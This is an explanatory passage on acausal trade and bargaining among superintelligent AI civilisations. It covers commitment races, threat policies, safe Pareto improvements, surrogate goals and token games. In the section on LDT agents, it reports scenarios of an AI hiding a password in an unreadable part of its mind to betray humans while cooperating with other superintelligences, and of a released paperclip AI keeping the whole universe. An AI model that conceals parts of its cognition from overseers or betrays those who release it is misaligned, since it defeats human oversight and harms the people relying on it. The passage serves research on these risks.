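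Kokotajlo argues that even a superintelligence might make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure to commit is strongest early on, before an agent has thought the matter through. He adds that an AI can bind itself much more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code.

### Deciding in advance how to respond

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to fear information. Before simulating B, for example, A could adopt a policy of accepting half the surplus or more and refusing anything less, whatever the simulation shows. If B predicts this, it gains nothing by demanding 60 per cent, so A can safely simulate B.

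This makes looking harmless if A has chosen a good policy, but A has to choose that policy using what it believed beforehand. Soto answered that letting your actions depend on new information sometimes helps you and sometimes gets you exploited, and that which to expect depends on your beliefs. In the 60 per cent example, an agent should commit if it expects nine in ten others to look first, but not if it expects only seven in ten to. Two agents that both expect nine in ten would commit and get nothing, even though each chose the best policy given its beliefs.

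One reader suggested that agents should respond to their own calculations but stay updateless about what they observe. No agent would then have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto accepted that superintelligences might all settle on this policy but doubted that they would, because an agent that ignored some of its calculations could exploit those that didn't. The suggestion is particularly risky for acausal traders, since everything they know about each other comes from calculation.

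A softer policy makes small disagreements about fairness much less harmful. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends sometimes accepting unfair terms, but not often enough for anyone to profit from proposing them. If A thinks B should get 61.8 galaxies and B asks for 66.7, A can accept with a probability just below 61.8/66.7, or about 93 per cent. B then expects slightly less than if it had asked for 61.8, and the deal fails only about 7 per cent of the time. If B asked for 90 galaxies, A would accept about 69 per cent of the time.

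A commenter on DiGiovanni's agenda thought that smart LDT agents would solve the whole problem this way. DiGiovanni replied that B may be irrational to make a greedy commitment if it knows A's policy, but B might have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy. A's policy would then limit the damage but not prevent it.

### Telling threats from offers

A partner that can predict A can also threaten it. B might resolve to fill a few galaxies with something A hates, such as suffering, unless A makes granite spheres. A civilisation that never models anyone else wouldn't respond to such a threat, so nobody has a reason to make one, but a civilisation that searches for partners loses this protection.

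The usual defence is a policy of ignoring threats. Suppose B gains 10 units if A gives in and loses 1 if it has to carry out the threat. If A gives in with probability *g*, B expects to gain 10*g* − (1 − *g*), which is positive only when *g* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If A gives in less often than that, and B knows it, B does better by making no threat. Giving in encourages others to extort you too, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, whereas successful bargaining gives nobody a reason to harm you.

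Nate Soares considers people who plan to run many copies of an AI and deny them any reward unless the original spared humanity. He regards this as a threat and expects an LDT agent to ignore it. If people make the threat because it might work, it fails, since the agent can remove their reason for making it by refusing to comply. They would have to be willing to carry it out while knowing that it achieved nothing, and Soares doubts that even this would work. Matolcsi's plan offers the AI planets instead of threatening it.

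Many cases are harder to classify. Suppose B will provide triangles only if A makes spheres. This is an offer if making triangles takes resources that B would otherwise use for itself. It is a threat if B produces the triangles anyway as a by-product and would have to go out of its way to destroy them. Similarly, paying rent to avoid eviction isn't giving in to a threat, according to the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, because the landlord would evict the tenant in order to rent to someone else. A tenant who treated eviction as a threat and refused to pay would lose the flat.

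The test is what B would do if it couldn't influence A. A can't observe this, but it could simulate B facing a version of A that never responds. However, B might have altered itself to pass the test. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder, but not to avoid another driver who has turned into a boulder because people swerve for boulders. The two behave identically on the road, so the driver can distinguish them only by knowing how each came to be there. Similarly, A would need to know B's history, which a distant civilisation is likely to get wrong even if it has an accurate model of B's values.

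### LDT agents aren't generous

Soares also argues against the common idea that LDT agents will be friendly towards one another. They cooperate only when cooperating gets them more of what they want, so they defect against an opponent that cooperates no matter what. Soares's example of such an opponent is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

An exception arises if one opponent in ten is such a rock and the other nine cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with both them and the rock. An LDT agent would then cooperate with the rock too. But Soares doubts that enough wealthy agents insist on cooperation with rocks to make it worthwhile.

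LDT agents also don't repay trust that doesn't depend on what they will really do. Soares imagines people who have locked up an AI that wants only paperclips. They can't fully understand its code, but they guess that it has a 50 per cent chance of giving them half the universe if they release it, so they let it out. They would also have released an AI that looked the same to them but would betray them. The AI therefore gets twice as many paperclips by keeping the whole universe as it would by giving them half.

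The earlier result that 55 per cent prediction accuracy can be enough for trade assumed that the predictor is that accurate whichever choice the agent makes. A predictor who trusts everybody will be right 55 per cent of the time if 55 per cent of agents are trustworthy, but gives nobody a reason to be trustworthy.

An agent could also be honest with some partners and not with others. Soares describes an AI that hides the password "potato" in a part of its mind that humans can't read. It cooperates with superintelligences that can find the password but betrays humans. Two equally capable superintelligences would be less vulnerable to this trick if they could inspect each other directly. In separate universes, each has only its own reconstruction of the other's mind, which could easily be missing a small hidden part.

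### Improvements that don't require agreement about fairness

Other researchers accept that agents may never agree on what is fair, and try to limit the resulting harm. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves nobody worse off, whatever strategies they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would otherwise go to war over some territory. They hold a lottery for it instead, and each side's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war.

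Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. Suppose A modifies itself to care as much about preventing grey cubes as about preventing suffering. B can then threaten to make cubes instead of causing suffering. A gives in as often as before, but if bargaining fails, B makes harmless cubes. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year.

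*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that this doesn't harm the threatener, whereas a commitment never to give in does. But the threatener has to believe that the new goal is genuine. B could learn about A's surrogate goal only by modelling A, and a rough model might include A's hatred of suffering but not the cubes.

DiGiovanni and colleagues designed programs that renegotiate after failing to agree. In their example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting between two people. One time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant might insist on the time its own person prefers because it expects the other to give way.

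A renegotiating program keeps its original strategy as a default. It works out what the two defaults would produce together, and if the result is wasteful, it looks for an improvement that the other program will also accept. Each program can list a set of acceptable outcomes, so they don't have to propose the same one. If the sets don't overlap, they use their defaults.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by using a program willing to renegotiate up to a minimum level. That level is the player's worst payoff in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. The main assumption is that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. In the scheduling example, both people are then sure to get at least 1.

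For A and B's 100 galaxies, however, this guarantee is no better than having no deal. Giving B the entire surplus would be efficient, so A's worst efficient payoff is zero, which is also what A gets without a deal. The same is true of B. Their sets of acceptable outcomes might still overlap, but the theorem doesn't ensure it. The guarantee would help if A and B would otherwise carry out threats that left both far below zero. So this method is better at preventing disasters than at ensuring trade.

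Other improvements can raise payoffs even when bargaining doesn't break down. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied *token games*. Players first commit to act in the real game according to the token game's result, then announce moves that mean nothing in themselves. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) also let players make payments. One example is a version of Chicken in which A gains slightly more than B from winning.

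| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | A −9, B −9 | A −6, B −9 |
| A dares, B swerves | A 6, B 1 | A 6, B 1 |
| A swerves, B dares | A 1, B 5 | A 2, B 5 |
| Both swerve | A 3, B 3 | A 3.6, B 3 |

A's payoff in the token game is always 0.8 times its original payoff plus 1.2, and B's doesn't change. Both players therefore face the same strategic choice and should make the same moves as they would have in the original game. A does better in three of the four cases, and B never does worse. For example, if A swerves and B dares in the token game, then in reality A dares, B swerves, and A transfers 4 units to B. The transfer changes A's payoff from 6 to 2 and B's from 1 to 5.

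In randomly generated two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that token games could provide a safe improvement about 46 per cent of the time with payments and 9 per cent without them. But a game often has several safe improvements, and the players may prefer different ones. Choosing between them is another bargaining problem, and payments tend to make it harder because they let players shift gains from one to the other. The players also commit jointly before the game begins, whereas agents in separate universes would have to invent the same token game independently. These agents could pay each other only by making more of what the other wants.

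Safe improvements could also lead an agent to demand more, because it expects a failed negotiation to do little harm, just as insured drivers might take more risks. DiGiovanni suggests that a partner could agree to an improvement only if the other agent's demands are the same as they would have been if the partner had refused it. To check this, the partner needs to know what the other agent would have demanded after a refusal. A civilisation with B's exact code could find out by running B against an invented partner that refuses the improvement, but one with only a rough model of B would have to guess.

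DiGiovanni expects powerful AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that they or their overseers might first make hasty commitments that rule out these improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* describes initial tests of whether current models are willing to make such commitments. A civilisation that made such a commitment early in its history could later find an ideal partner and be unable to accept a change that would leave both better off.
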